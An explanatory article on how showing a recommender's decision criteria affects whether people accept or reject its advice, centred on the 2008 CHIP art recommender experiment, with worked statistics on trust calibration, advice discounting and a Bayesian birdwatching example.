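# Transparent decision criteria and the rejection of correct recommendations

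## What a system can show, and what it means to accept it

Recommender systems are programs that search collections too large to search by hand and pick out the few items a person is likely to want, such as films, songs, cameras or paintings. Decision aids advise on problems that have a correct answer, such as diagnosis or forecasting. Both can show some of how they reached their advice, which researchers call transparency. Since around 2000, many researchers have expected transparency to make people more willing to take the advice. It sometimes does, but it can also give people a reason to reject good advice.

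Suppose a museum website recommends a seventeenth-century harbour scene to a visitor who would like it very much if she looked at it properly. The site explains that the picture shares a theme (ships) and a period with two paintings she rated highly. But she liked those two for their colour and sense of movement, and ships bore her, so the reason seems poor to her even though the recommendation is right. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) reports this mismatch in a real art recommender in Amsterdam. The recommender's users gave colour, movement or family history as reasons for liking a work, while the software used labels such as artist and theme.

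The theme and the period are the software's decision criteria, meaning the features, rules or reasons on which it bases a recommendation. A criteria mismatch is the difference between these and the criteria the visitor herself would use. It is not obvious whether she should scroll past the harbour scene. She may miss a painting she would love, but she has also learned that the software has no record of what she looks for in a picture.

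### Four things a system can disclose

The website could have described its general procedure instead of the criteria for this one painting. A content-based method compares the labels on works a visitor rated highly with the labels on everything else, while a collaborative one finds people with similar ratings and recommends what they liked. The website could also have shown its confidence, such as "80 per cent sure", or its past performance, such as the share of its earlier suggestions that visitors went on to enjoy.

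Only the criteria and the procedure give the visitor reasons she can compare with her own. She can doubt a figure such as "80 per cent sure", but it gives her no reasoning to dispute. Confidence displays can still do harm. In a 2003 study summarised by Cramer and colleagues, McNee and colleagues marked the riskier suggestions in a film recommender. Overall satisfaction rose, but the more experienced users were less satisfied after being instructed about the marker.

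*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, process control and similar machinery, gives an older, different classification of what people can know about a machine: performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Criteria and general procedure both fall under process. Purpose is easy to forget. For example, a shop may build its recommender partly to clear old stock, and customers would not learn this from an honest list of product features.

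### Acceptance, trust and competence

Accepting a recommendation means following one piece of advice, while accepting a system means being willing to use it or hand the task over to it. A film fan can take tonight's suggestion and still insist on choosing next week's film without the system. The two kinds of acceptance did not correlate in the Amsterdam study, which is a good reason to check which kind the experimenters measured whenever someone claims that transparency "increases acceptance".

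When advice is a number, people can accept it partially. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Weight on advice measures how far the judge moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. For choices between fixed options, experimenters count how often people switch to the advised answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

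Trust is an attitude, while acceptance is an action. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

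Perceived competence is how good the user believes the system is at its task. Trust is broader because it also includes the user's beliefs about the intentions of the system or the people behind it. A shopper may rate a store's recommender as highly competent because she is convinced it knows her taste exactly, yet trust it little because she suspects it steers her towards the more expensive items she likes.

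A system's actual competence is how well it performs by some stated measure, and people's beliefs about it can be badly wrong. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and exactly equalled theirs, yet participants still had more confidence in themselves. According to Cramer and colleagues (2007), Muir found that any sign of incompetence in automation lowered trust, even when performance did not suffer. A silly-looking reason printed next to a sound recommendation could easily be such a sign.

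Most accuracy measures are based on results, but Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, in *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, scored an art recommender on how well its criteria matched its users' stated interests. The choice of measure also matters, because a system could do well on results and badly on criteria.

### Correct and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Cross the quality of the recommendation with what the user does about it and there are four outcomes.

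| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is correct** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Lee and See give an industrial example of each error. In a case of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

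The table leaves out what the user thought beforehand. A visitor who had already picked the harbour scene does not show any reliance by agreeing with a recommendation of it. Strictly, then, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly counts only the cases in which either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong first decision despite correct advice, and over-reliance is switching from a right first decision to follow wrong advice. The field has not settled on this stricter count. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the plain table, ten took the first decision into account, and two used a third scheme that measures how far the technology dominates its users.

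Both errors occur in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of human teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. The percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error happened more times.

Accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one also do different amounts of harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers should guard against over-reliance first. A community health worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right where the fallback is decent, but rejecting good advice is the more harmful mistake where people's unaided judgement is poor.

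### What makes a recommendation correct

All of this assumes that someone can say which recommendations are correct. In principle, that is simple when the task has a known answer, such as predicting a temperature that will later be measured or finding the shortest route. But correctness is judged in hindsight, and a person may have had good reason at the time to doubt a recommendation that later proved correct. "Under-reliance" therefore describes the outcome and is not necessarily a criticism of the person.

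Matters of taste have no external correct answer, so the usual substitute is the user's considered preference, roughly what she thinks of the thing once she knows it. *over and underestimation in different product domains* treats a person's final rating as the true estimate and measures how far the first impression fell from it. Its respondents judged overestimates more harshly than underestimates, especially for products that require a large investment, which suggests that people mind buying a disappointing product more than missing a good one.

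That standard is hard to apply. A visitor can tell within seconds whether she likes a recommended painting, but nobody can check a film recommendation without watching the film. Someone who turns a film down because of the reason given will usually never find out that she would have enjoyed it. Lee and See describe the same loop in automation, where people don't use a machine they distrust and so see little of what it can do. Preferences can also change. One of the Amsterdam participants found an artwork uninteresting until she read its description, so a recommendation may become correct partly because of the information shown with it.

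### Agreeing with the result, agreeing with the criteria

The table records what people do with a recommendation, but not what they think of the reasons for it. A visitor can stop at the harbour scene and like it, yet still think ships were a poor reason for showing it to her. Conversely, a driver who wants the fastest route may approve of a navigation program that uses speed as its criterion, but should ignore its advice if its map doesn't show that a bridge on the route is closed.

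Bad reasons for a good recommendation matter because they affect how much to trust the next one. Lee and See note that people who understand how a machine works can use that knowledge to estimate how well it will perform, even in situations where they have not yet seen it operate. A correct recommendation based on irrelevant criteria might be luck. On this view, the visitor who thinks less of the website after reading about ships is making a sensible inference about its future suggestions, even if she is wrong to skip this one.

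The inference is only as good as the user's own criteria, though. In tasks with a known answer, the cues a person favours may predict worse than the system's, and then the mismatch is evidence against the person's cues. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that, in the explanations that came with AI answers, the features that predicted a correct answer differed from the features that people trusted. In matters of taste, the user's criteria carry more authority because her enjoyment determines whether a recommendation is good, but she may not know very well why she likes things.

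An explanation can be incorrect while the recommendation is correct, or the other way round, a problem Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Morrison and colleagues. The reasons displayed sometimes oversimplify or misdescribe how the system reached its result. A user who rejects advice because of such an explanation is comparing her own criteria with ones the system never used.

### From more acceptance to better-placed trust

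Early studies of explanations mostly tested whether they made recommendations more acceptable. In 2000 Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining one film recommendation and, as Cramer and colleagues report, asked participants how likely they would be to see the film. A histogram of other users' ratings was the most convincing. References to the system's past performance, to similar films the person had rated, or to content such as a favourite actress also worked well. Some explanations lowered acceptance, including those that used correlations between items, which participants had trouble understanding. The histogram may have worked best partly because it shows no feature of the film that a viewer could think irrelevant.

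Two years later Sinha and Swearingen studied five music recommenders and found that people liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when they understood why the system had made them. This is a correlation, and liking a song could instead make it easier to understand why the system recommended it. A 2007 experiment by Wang and Benbasat gave firmer support. Their program advised people on digital cameras, and explanations of its reasoning raised users' belief in its competence.

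These studies made it reasonable to expect that explanations would help. But Herlocker's participants reported whether they intended to see a film, which measures persuasion, and not whether they would have enjoyed it. An explanation would have scored just as well if it had persuaded them to see bad films. Bilgic and Mooney argued in 2005 that explanations should help users judge a recommendation's quality accurately, not just promote it.

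Lee and See had already stated an aim that covers both errors: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They call the fit between a person's trust and a machine's capability calibration, a word that also means how closely perceived competence follows actual competence. Beyond good average calibration, they want trust to have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to the functions and moments in which the machine is good. A user whose trust had all three properties would accept the harbour scene but stay wary of the same website's advice on, say, modern sculpture.

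Lee and See recommend showing operators the process as one way to encourage appropriate trust. They expect operators to tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if those algorithms seem capable of achieving their goals in the situation at hand. A display of criteria can make the algorithms understandable without making them seem capable, as it does for the visitor who reads about ships. Lee and See also suggest simplifying the algorithms, even though this may make the system less capable, because in some circumstances a simpler system could be preferable to a better one that people cannot follow well enough to trust appropriately.

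## The art recommender experiment of 2008

The Amsterdam art recommender is called CHIP (Cultural Heritage Information Personalisation) and draws on the collection of the Rijksmuseum, the Dutch national museum. Cramer and colleagues tested it in an experiment published in 2008, and some of them reanalysed the data in a workshop paper the same year. The researchers expected people who could see CHIP's criteria to accept more of its recommendations, trust it more and think it more competent, provided that, unlike the visitor who has no interest in ships, they found the criteria suitable.

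### Three versions of one recommender

Experts on the museum's staff had labelled each work with its artist, place, period, themes, genre, materials and techniques. CHIP users rated works one at a time with one to three stars. CHIP, a content-based recommender, kept a profile of the labels on works the user rated highly. It also used the broader categories above each label, so liking a statue of Zeus could count in favour of other gods. After several ratings, recommendations appeared at the bottom of the screen, and users could rate these too, changing the profile further.

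The experiment used three versions of CHIP, which differed only in what appeared beneath each recommended work. The plain version had only the rating stars. The explanation version added a "why?" link that opened a window listing the properties the work shared with others the user had rated highly. The confidence version added a percentage showing CHIP's confidence that the user would find the work interesting.

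All three versions displayed the works that the user had liked and disliked, so even people with the plain version could tell that CHIP used their ratings. The explanation version added the criteria that led from those ratings to a particular recommendation.

### Choosing six works

Each participant had an individual session of 45 minutes to three hours and thought aloud while a researcher watched. Participants had to choose six works for a short presentation about their own taste in art. They could choose any work they had seen, whether CHIP had recommended it or had only offered it for rating. The researchers measured acceptance of recommendations mainly by counting how many of the six were recommended works.

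To measure acceptance of the system, the researchers asked participants to imagine being offered a free limited-edition print of one work from a further 700 that CHIP had not yet shown. Participants could choose the work by leafing through a catalogue for two minutes, with one work to a page, or by picking one of three works suggested by CHIP. They then answered questions on trust and competence on a seven-point scale and gave an interview.

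The researchers recruited participants through their own professional and personal networks. The participants were well educated and 34 years old on average, and a few knew a lot about art. The statistical analysis covers 60 of the 82 participants, of whom 22 used the plain version, 19 the explanation version and 19 the confidence version.

Cramer and colleagues excluded people who ran into technical faults, never noticed the recommendations or received none. Some of those who received none were "tough critics" who rated hardly anything highly, and a few took offence at the implication that they had no interest in art. These may well be the people most inclined to reject recommendations, so excluding them affects how far one can trust the comparison.

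The researchers also dropped anyone with the explanation version who never used the "why?" link. That makes sense for studying the effect of reading an explanation, but they did not filter the other two groups this way. People who ask why CHIP recommended a picture are probably more interested in its recommendations to begin with, and the plain group still included people who would never have asked. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from who remained in them. The paper does not report how many people they dropped for this reason.

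*User Interaction with User-Adaptive Information Filters* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2007) describes a pilot study of an earlier version of CHIP that had a "why?" button. None of the participants used it, and the researchers could not tell whether they had overlooked the button or did not need it.

### More recommendations chosen, without more trust

People with the explanation version understood CHIP better. They rated their own understanding at 4.9 out of 7 on average, against 4.4 for people with the plain version. The researchers also checked what people knew by marking 21 participants' statements about how CHIP works as accurate or inaccurate. Participants with explanations got a larger share of their statements right. One person without explanations thought that CHIP relied on other users' ratings, and another could not say anything about how it worked.

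How well these 21 people thought they understood CHIP was almost unrelated to how well they did. The correlation was 0.005, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

Participants with explanations also put more recommended works into their final six. The other measures barely differed.

| | Plain (22 people) | Explanation (19) | Confidence (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six, median | 1 | 2 | 2 |
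| Perceived competence, median out of 7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Trust, median out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Intent to use CHIP again, median out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Would let CHIP propose the print | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The rise in chosen recommendations was statistically significant only for the group that saw explanations. The confidence group also had a median of 2, but its difference from the plain group could easily be due to chance. The results can differ despite the equal medians because the significance test uses everyone's score, while a median is a coarse summary when scores run only from 0 to 6.

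The researchers mostly used one-tailed tests to compare the explanation and plain versions. These tests can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, here an increase, so no decrease could have counted as significant, however large. The increase in chosen recommendations would also be significant in a stricter two-tailed test (p = 0.026, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect). The medians show no sign of an undetected decrease, since every one is higher in the explanation group than in the plain group.

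The experiment therefore did not show that people reject more recommendations when they can see the criteria. They accepted more.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explanations don't increase trust or perceived competence. The groups were so small that the researchers had a good chance of detecting a rise in trust only if it was at least about 0.8 of a point on the seven-point scale. They would usually have missed a real rise of half a point.

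The experiment also did not count rejections of correct recommendations. Participants could choose only six works, so they might leave out a recommended picture they liked because they liked six others more. Measuring under-reliance would have required asking them about the recommendations they left out. There is better evidence about the works they chose. Eight weeks later, 53 of the 60 participants answered a follow-up questionnaire and still found their favourites interesting, so the explanations do not seem to have led people to choose pictures they soon stopped liking.

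People accepted more of CHIP's suggestions when it explained them, but they were no more willing to let it choose a print for them. In interviews, they said they preferred to choose art themselves. Their decision seemed to depend mostly on whether they expected to find something acceptable in the catalogue within two minutes. If they did, they had little need for a recommender, however well it explained its suggestions. An explanation can help people see what is interesting about a picture without giving them a reason to hand over a task they enjoy.

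People who trusted CHIP more were more likely to choose it for the print (a correlation of 0.453), and those who thought it more competent were more willing to use it again (0.663). Explanations might have raised acceptance of the system by changing these beliefs, but on average they had no measurable effect on them.

### Criteria that users disputed

The interviews may partly explain why not. One participant, an art expert, disagreed with some of the works' labels and found the criteria and explanations too simplistic. Cramer and colleagues connect this with earlier work by Fogg and Tseng, who expected people to judge a computer's output more critically on subjects they know well.

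CHIP gave some people with less knowledge "militia paintings" as a reason for a recommendation, meaning group portraits of the civic guards who once defended Dutch towns. Not all of them knew what a militia painting was or why they should want to see one, while one of the experts thought the term too crude. Rewording it for one kind of user would not have satisfied the other.

Some objections rested on a misunderstanding. CHIP's explanation window listed only the properties that a work shared with the user's favourites, though the works had many more. A few participants opened their first explanation, saw only one or two properties and decided that CHIP used too few criteria, so the display made the system look less competent than it was. Others wrongly thought that CHIP drew its recommendations from the written descriptions of the works.

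The explanations also let people notice what the museum's labels left out, such as a person's emotional response to a picture. People using the plain version had more trouble telling whether a poor recommendation came from missing labels, too few ratings or something else.

People with the confidence version never saw CHIP's reasons, so they could not object to them, but they could compare the percentages with their own reactions. Seven participants remarked on a discrepancy. One liked a work that CHIP was 8 per cent sure about and disliked another at 27 per cent. Most of the percentages stayed below 50 while CHIP was still learning. One person therefore felt that CHIP had no idea what he or she liked, whereas another appreciated knowing that the recommendations were uncertain. On average, the group rated the usefulness of the percentages slightly below neutral.

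Based on the interviews, Cramer and colleagues suggest that explanations may have made the differences between a user's reasoning and CHIP's more obvious, even when the user liked the recommendation. But they doubt that these differences decided the outcome, because people who received explanations did not think CHIP was less competent.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The average could stay the same because explanations affected nobody's opinion of CHIP, or because they raised the opinion of people who agreed with the criteria and lowered that of people who disagreed. The researchers suggest something similar about trust, saying that the limitations people noticed might have cancelled out the benefits of transparency. To tell which happened, one would need to know how well the criteria suited each person and whether the people they suited thought more highly of the system.

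The earlier pilot found weak evidence of a negative effect. The seven participants who could see the topics in their profile were less convinced than the other eight that CHIP's recommendations improved with their feedback. The researchers called this significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), but because the result was the opposite of what they expected, a two-tailed test is fairer and gives p ≈ 0.07. Seeing the topics also did not make participants feel they understood CHIP better, so confusion could explain their doubts as easily as disagreement.

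### Scoring each profile against its owner

In the workshop paper, Cramer and colleagues provided a measure for each person and examined whether transparency improves calibration, the fit between perceived and actual competence. They used the records of 57 participants: 22 with the plain version, 17 with explanations and 18 with percentages. They excluded three other people because their log files were missing.

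In the interview, each participant had explained why she liked each of her six favourites. The researchers turned her answers into a list of interests. They kept statements such as "dark colours", "Amsterdam" and "my dad had a collection of these". They removed repetitions, remarks such as "cute" that gave no reason for liking a work, and answers they could not interpret, such as "aesthetics, can't really explain it". Then they compared the list with the concepts in the participant's CHIP profile. They matched flexibly, so an interest in Hinduism could match "Asian art". Two coders did this separately and agreed closely.

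From the number of matches they calculated three scores:

- Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of concepts in the profile. It falls when the profile contains many things the person did not mention.
- Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of interests the person named. It falls when the profile misses things she cares about.
- The F-score combines the two: 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall).

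Suppose the visitor with no interest in ships names eight interests. Her profile holds 20 concepts, and four of them match. Precision is 4/20, or 0.2, and recall is 4/8, or 0.5. The F-score is 2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. If she rates many more works highly, her profile may grow to 40 concepts and match a fifth interest. Recall rises to 5/8, about 0.63, but precision drops to 5/40, about 0.13.

The real scores were low, averaging 0.18 for precision and 0.27 for recall, partly because of the method. Participants had explained their liking for only six works and named about eight interests on average, while their profiles held about 21 concepts. If someone loved still lifes but had none among her six works, "still life" counted against her profile. The researchers therefore warn against reading the scores as absolute measures of CHIP's accuracy and use them only to compare participants.

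The researchers had hoped that people who could see the criteria would notice mistakes and steer CHIP towards a better profile. But median precision was significantly lower with explanations (0.067) than with the plain version (0.182). Recall was higher with explanations (0.333 against 0.174), but not significantly.

Cramer and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed interests missing from the explanations and tried to add them by rating more works highly, since they could not edit the concepts directly. Some also worried that a low rating would make CHIP drop related works that they might like for other reasons. The researchers are unsure of this account because recall did not rise significantly.

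The medians fit the idea that people with explanations ended up with longer profiles. Recall divided by precision gives the number of profile concepts for each interest a person named. Dividing the medians gives about five with explanations and about one with the plain version. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the gap is wide. It may come from how people used the explanations, or from dropping everyone who never asked for one, if the people who remained were keener and gave more high ratings.

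### One significant correlation out of nine

The researchers then correlated each score with participants' perceptions of CHIP's competence. A positive correlation means that people with better-matching profiles tended to consider the system more competent.

| Correlation of perceived competence with | Explanation (17 people) | Plain (22) | Confidence (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.355 |
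| Recall | 0.519* | 0.043 | 0.273 |
| F-score | 0.390 | −0.090 | 0.380 |

*The only correlation that reached significance.

With explanations, people tended to think CHIP more competent the better it had captured their interests. With the plain version, there was practically no such relation. This would be expected if disclosing the criteria raised some people's opinion of CHIP and lowered others', leaving the average about the same. If so, the mismatches in the interviews did affect people's judgement, and this was partly good, because people doubted CHIP most where its profile of them was poorest.

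The evidence for this is weak, however, because a correlation from 17 people is very imprecise. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.05 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.519, and −0.39 to 0.46 for the plain version's 0.043. The data are compatible with a strong relation in one group and none in the other, but also with the same moderate relation in both.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. If all nine true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one would reach significance at the 0.05 level. The true figure is different because the F-score is calculated from the other two scores, so the tests were not independent. The p-value for recall was 0.016 on a one-tailed test, which is above the threshold of about 0.006 that a simple correction for nine tests would require.

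More important, Cramer and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups. One correlation was significant and the other wasn't, but this does not make them significantly different from each other. Fisher's transformation allows a rough check by converting each correlation *r* into ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), a quantity whose margin of error depends mainly on group size. The two correlations become 0.575 and 0.043, a difference of 0.532. The standard error of that difference is √(1/14 + 1/19), or about 0.352, so z is about 1.5, below the 1.96 that a two-tailed test requires. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight.

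Perceived competence correlated with the F-score, the researchers' chosen measure of actual competence, almost equally in the group that saw explanations (0.390) and the confidence group, which saw percentages (0.380). The correlation with precision was slightly higher in the confidence group. Explanations did better only on recall, and that difference could even more easily be due to chance. Perhaps percentages also helped people judge CHIP, since they could compare each number with their own reaction to the picture. In that case, it would be wrong to credit the criteria in particular. Or the correlations may just be noisy.

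Profile length might also partly explain the relation between recall and perceived competence. Across all 57 participants, longer profiles went with higher recall (a correlation of 0.645), as in the invented example. Someone who enjoys the session may rate many works highly, which lengthens her profile and raises her recall, and she may also think well of CHIP because she enjoyed herself. Recall and perceived competence would then rise together even if participants had learned nothing from the explanations. The same could happen with the plain version, where no relation appeared, so profile length is not a complete explanation. But it could produce a stronger correlation in the explanation group if the profiles there varied more in length. Comparing people with profiles of similar length would help to settle this, although 17 people are too few to do it well.

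### Competence as agreement about criteria

If the correlation is real, its meaning still depends on how the researchers defined competence. They scored CHIP's criteria, not its results, so a mismatch between its criteria and the person's lowered its actual competence by definition, even if the person loved every picture it recommended.

Cramer and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a system is unlikely to make suitable recommendations if its criteria do not fit the user's needs. That is plausible as a general rule, but the harbour scene is an exception. A measure that counts poor reasons as incompetence cannot show whether the visitor would be wrong to think less of the system.

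The measure of perceived competence had a similar bias. Three of its eight questionnaire items were about reasons: whether CHIP's criteria were similar to the participant's own, whether it should use other criteria, and whether it failed to understand why she liked certain works. People who had read the explanations were much better able to answer these, so part of the correlation may show only that people can tell whether criteria resemble their own once they have seen them. The other five items were about whether the recommended works appealed to the participant and whether CHIP adapted well to her ratings. Correlating those five with recall separately would have shown whether people also judged the results more accurately.

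The interviews may have linked the two measures in another way. Participants gave their reasons for liking the six works after using CHIP, and those with the explanation version had by then read its labels. A person who found "Amsterdam" a convincing reason could have repeated it as her own, raising her recall, and would have been more likely to do so than someone unimpressed by the labels. Recall would then partly reflect how persuasive the explanations had been. Asking about people's interests before they used CHIP would have ruled this out.

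In their abstract, Cramer and colleagues say that seeing the concepts behind a recommendation "gave users a better assessment of how well the system worked". A safer reading is that it may have given users a better idea of how well the system's criteria matched their own. That is still useful to know, particularly when they are deciding whether to rely on CHIP for a kind of art it has not yet recommended to them.

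Cramer included both analyses in her doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), which lists precision, recall and the F-score alongside the measures of trust and acceptance. Its abstract groups six studies under two themes: the conflict between a system's autonomy and people's sense of control, and complex systems' use of social behaviour. The abstract draws no general conclusion about mismatched criteria.

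## How users compare the system's criteria with their own

The Amsterdam interviews showed that people notice when a recommender's criteria differ from their own, but there are several steps between noticing a mismatch and rejecting a recommendation.

For example, a birdwatcher photographs a small greenish bird that could be a chiffchaff or a willow warbler, two species that look very alike. She thinks it is a chiffchaff because its legs are dark, but her phone app suggests a willow warbler and lists long wingtips as the main reason. She notices that the app used a different feature from hers and considers how this affects its chances of being right. She then either accepts its answer or overrides it, which here means setting it aside and deciding for herself. If she overrides it, she might look at the bird again and still decide that it is a willow warbler.

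This process can fail at any step. If she knows nothing about warblers, she has no criteria to compare with the app's. If she already agrees with its answer, she may not read the reasons. If she notices a mismatch, she may decide the app is wrong, or she may learn that wingtips are worth checking.

### Why people favour their own reasons

People tend to start out biased towards their own side of the comparison. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. They attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's, which makes their own opinions seem better supported.

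A later experiment by Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, indicates the size of the effect. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and could then revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. On average they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, moving just over a quarter of the way towards it. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, and the best possible weight, which Yaniv calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

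The better-informed half of the students discounted advice more, giving it a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. This fits the explanation, because people who know more can think of more reasons for their own answers. However, adding 0.17 to the weight on every question would have reduced the average error by only 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, showing them the criteria should help. The experiments did not test this, because these advisers gave only a date. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, describes a closer test. In 2017 Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt asked people to think of reasons why some advice might be correct, or why it might be wrong. Reasons in favour reduced discounting and reasons against increased it. A list of criteria could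 therefore reduce or increase discounting. The birdwatcher may see long wingtips as a good reason she had overlooked, or as a bad one that gives her an objection she would not otherwise have had.

Seeing the adviser's reasons may also not be enough. In another experiment from the same review, Trouche and colleagues secretly swapped people's first estimates with the advice. People then favoured the adviser's estimate, thinking it was their own. Since they had not worked it out themselves, they seem to have favoured it only because they thought it was theirs, although they may have made up reasons for it on the spot.

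Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If the same is true when an app shows its criteria, one odd reason could hurt the app's reputation more than one sensible reason helps it. That is a guess, since people in these studies judged advisers who gave estimates without reasons.

### How much a mismatch should count

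Favouring one's own reasons is not always a mistake. If mismatches are more common when the app is wrong, the birdwatcher should trust it less after seeing one. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(right | mismatch) = P(right) × P(mismatch | right) ÷ P(mismatch)

The left-hand side is the probability that the app is right, given that its criteria do not match hers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app is right 70 per cent of the time. Its criteria match hers in 60 per cent of the cases in which it is right and in 30 per cent of those in which it is wrong. Over 1,000 birds, this gives:

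| | App right | App wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criteria match** | 420 | 90 | 510 |
| **Criteria mismatch** | 280 | 210 | 490 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The app is right in 280 of 490 cases (57 per cent) after a mismatch and in 420 of 510 (82 per cent) after a match. So she has good reason to trust it less after a mismatch, but even then it is more likely to be right than wrong.

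If she overrides every mismatch, she rejects 40 per cent of the app's correct answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones. Whether this helps depends on how many of those 490 birds she can identify correctly on her own. If she gets half of them right, she and the app together identify 420 + 245 = 665 birds correctly, or 66.5 per cent, which is worse than if she had accepted every answer. If she gets 65 per cent of them right, the joint result is 73.9 per cent.

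To find the break-even point, call her accuracy on the mismatched birds *u*. Overriding gives her 490 × *u* correct answers and accepting gives her 280, so the two are equal when *u* = 280 ÷ 490, or 57 per cent. This is the same as the app's accuracy after a mismatch, and that is true in general:

Change in joint accuracy from overriding = P(mismatch) × (*u* − P(right | mismatch))

The birdwatcher needs to be more accurate than the app only on the birds where their criteria differ, so she can improve the result even if she is less accurate overall. But those may also be the hardest birds, in which case she would be too optimistic if she judged by her general record. People can also misjudge how good they are at catching a system's mistakes.

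If she switched to the other species after every mismatch, she would be right only in the 210 cases in which the app was wrong, and joint accuracy would fall to 63 per cent. Switching improves accuracy only if a mismatch makes the app more likely to be wrong than right. For an app that is right 70 per cent of the time, mismatches would have to be more than 2.33 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) as common among its wrong answers as among its correct ones. In the example they are only 1.75 times as common.

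Now suppose that mismatches carry no information, and occur in 49 per cent of both the app's correct answers and its wrong ones. The app is then still right 70 per cent of the time after a mismatch, so she would gain from overriding it only if she were right more often than that. With the 65 per cent accuracy that helped her before, she brings the joint result down to 67.6 per cent. She could not tell from the screen which situation she was in, and to find out she would have to learn the correct answers afterwards and keep count.

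The calculation also leaves out whether she and the app agree on the species. If they agree for different reasons, the difference in criteria can be reassuring. Suppose she is right 65 per cent of the time, the app is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When both choose the same one of the two species, they are right 81 per cent of the time. If both had gone by leg colour, the same odd light could have misled them both, and their agreement would mean less. So if both sets of criteria have some merit, she has a reason not to abandon an answer just because the app used different criteria to reach it.

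### Thinking aloud about an AI's reasons

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues listened to 26 people as they compared a system's criteria with their own. Half of the participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and guessed each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher. Most participants had experience with machine learning.

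After some practice, each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation while thinking aloud. The AI was right in only 10 of the 16 because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes.

For eight of the cases, participants saw feature weights, which show how strongly each feature pushed the prediction one way or the other. These were bars on a chart in the income task and coloured highlights on influential words in the biographies. For the other eight cases, participants saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's predictions and the correct answers. Feature weights display decision criteria, whereas the examples are partly a track record, since they show whether the AI was right about similar people.

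Participants drew on three kinds of intuition, and each could lead them to override the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and decided to ignore the AI's prediction for one of them.
- Intuition about features. Two participants thought that age should count for more than education. Another noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct".
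- Intuition about the AI's limits. Participants grew doubtful when the AI had got similar cases wrong, or when they thought a case was too unusual for it.

In the income task, participants were right 61.1 per cent of the time alone, 60.6 per cent with feature weights and 71.1 per cent with examples. In the biography task, the figures were 60.0, 64.4 and 71.2 per cent. The AI alone was right on 62.5 per cent of these cases, so participants with examples did better than participants alone or the AI alone.

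| Who was right to begin with | Final answer right, with feature weights | Final answer right, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and AI | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Only the AI | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Only the participant | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Neither | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

In six cases, participants found the right answer alone and saw that the AI predicted the same answer, but switched to a wrong one after looking at the feature weights. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants disputing details, such as the precise weight of a feature. This never happened with examples. But six cases are few, and no group saw predictions without explanations, so some of these participants may have changed their minds regardless of the explanations.

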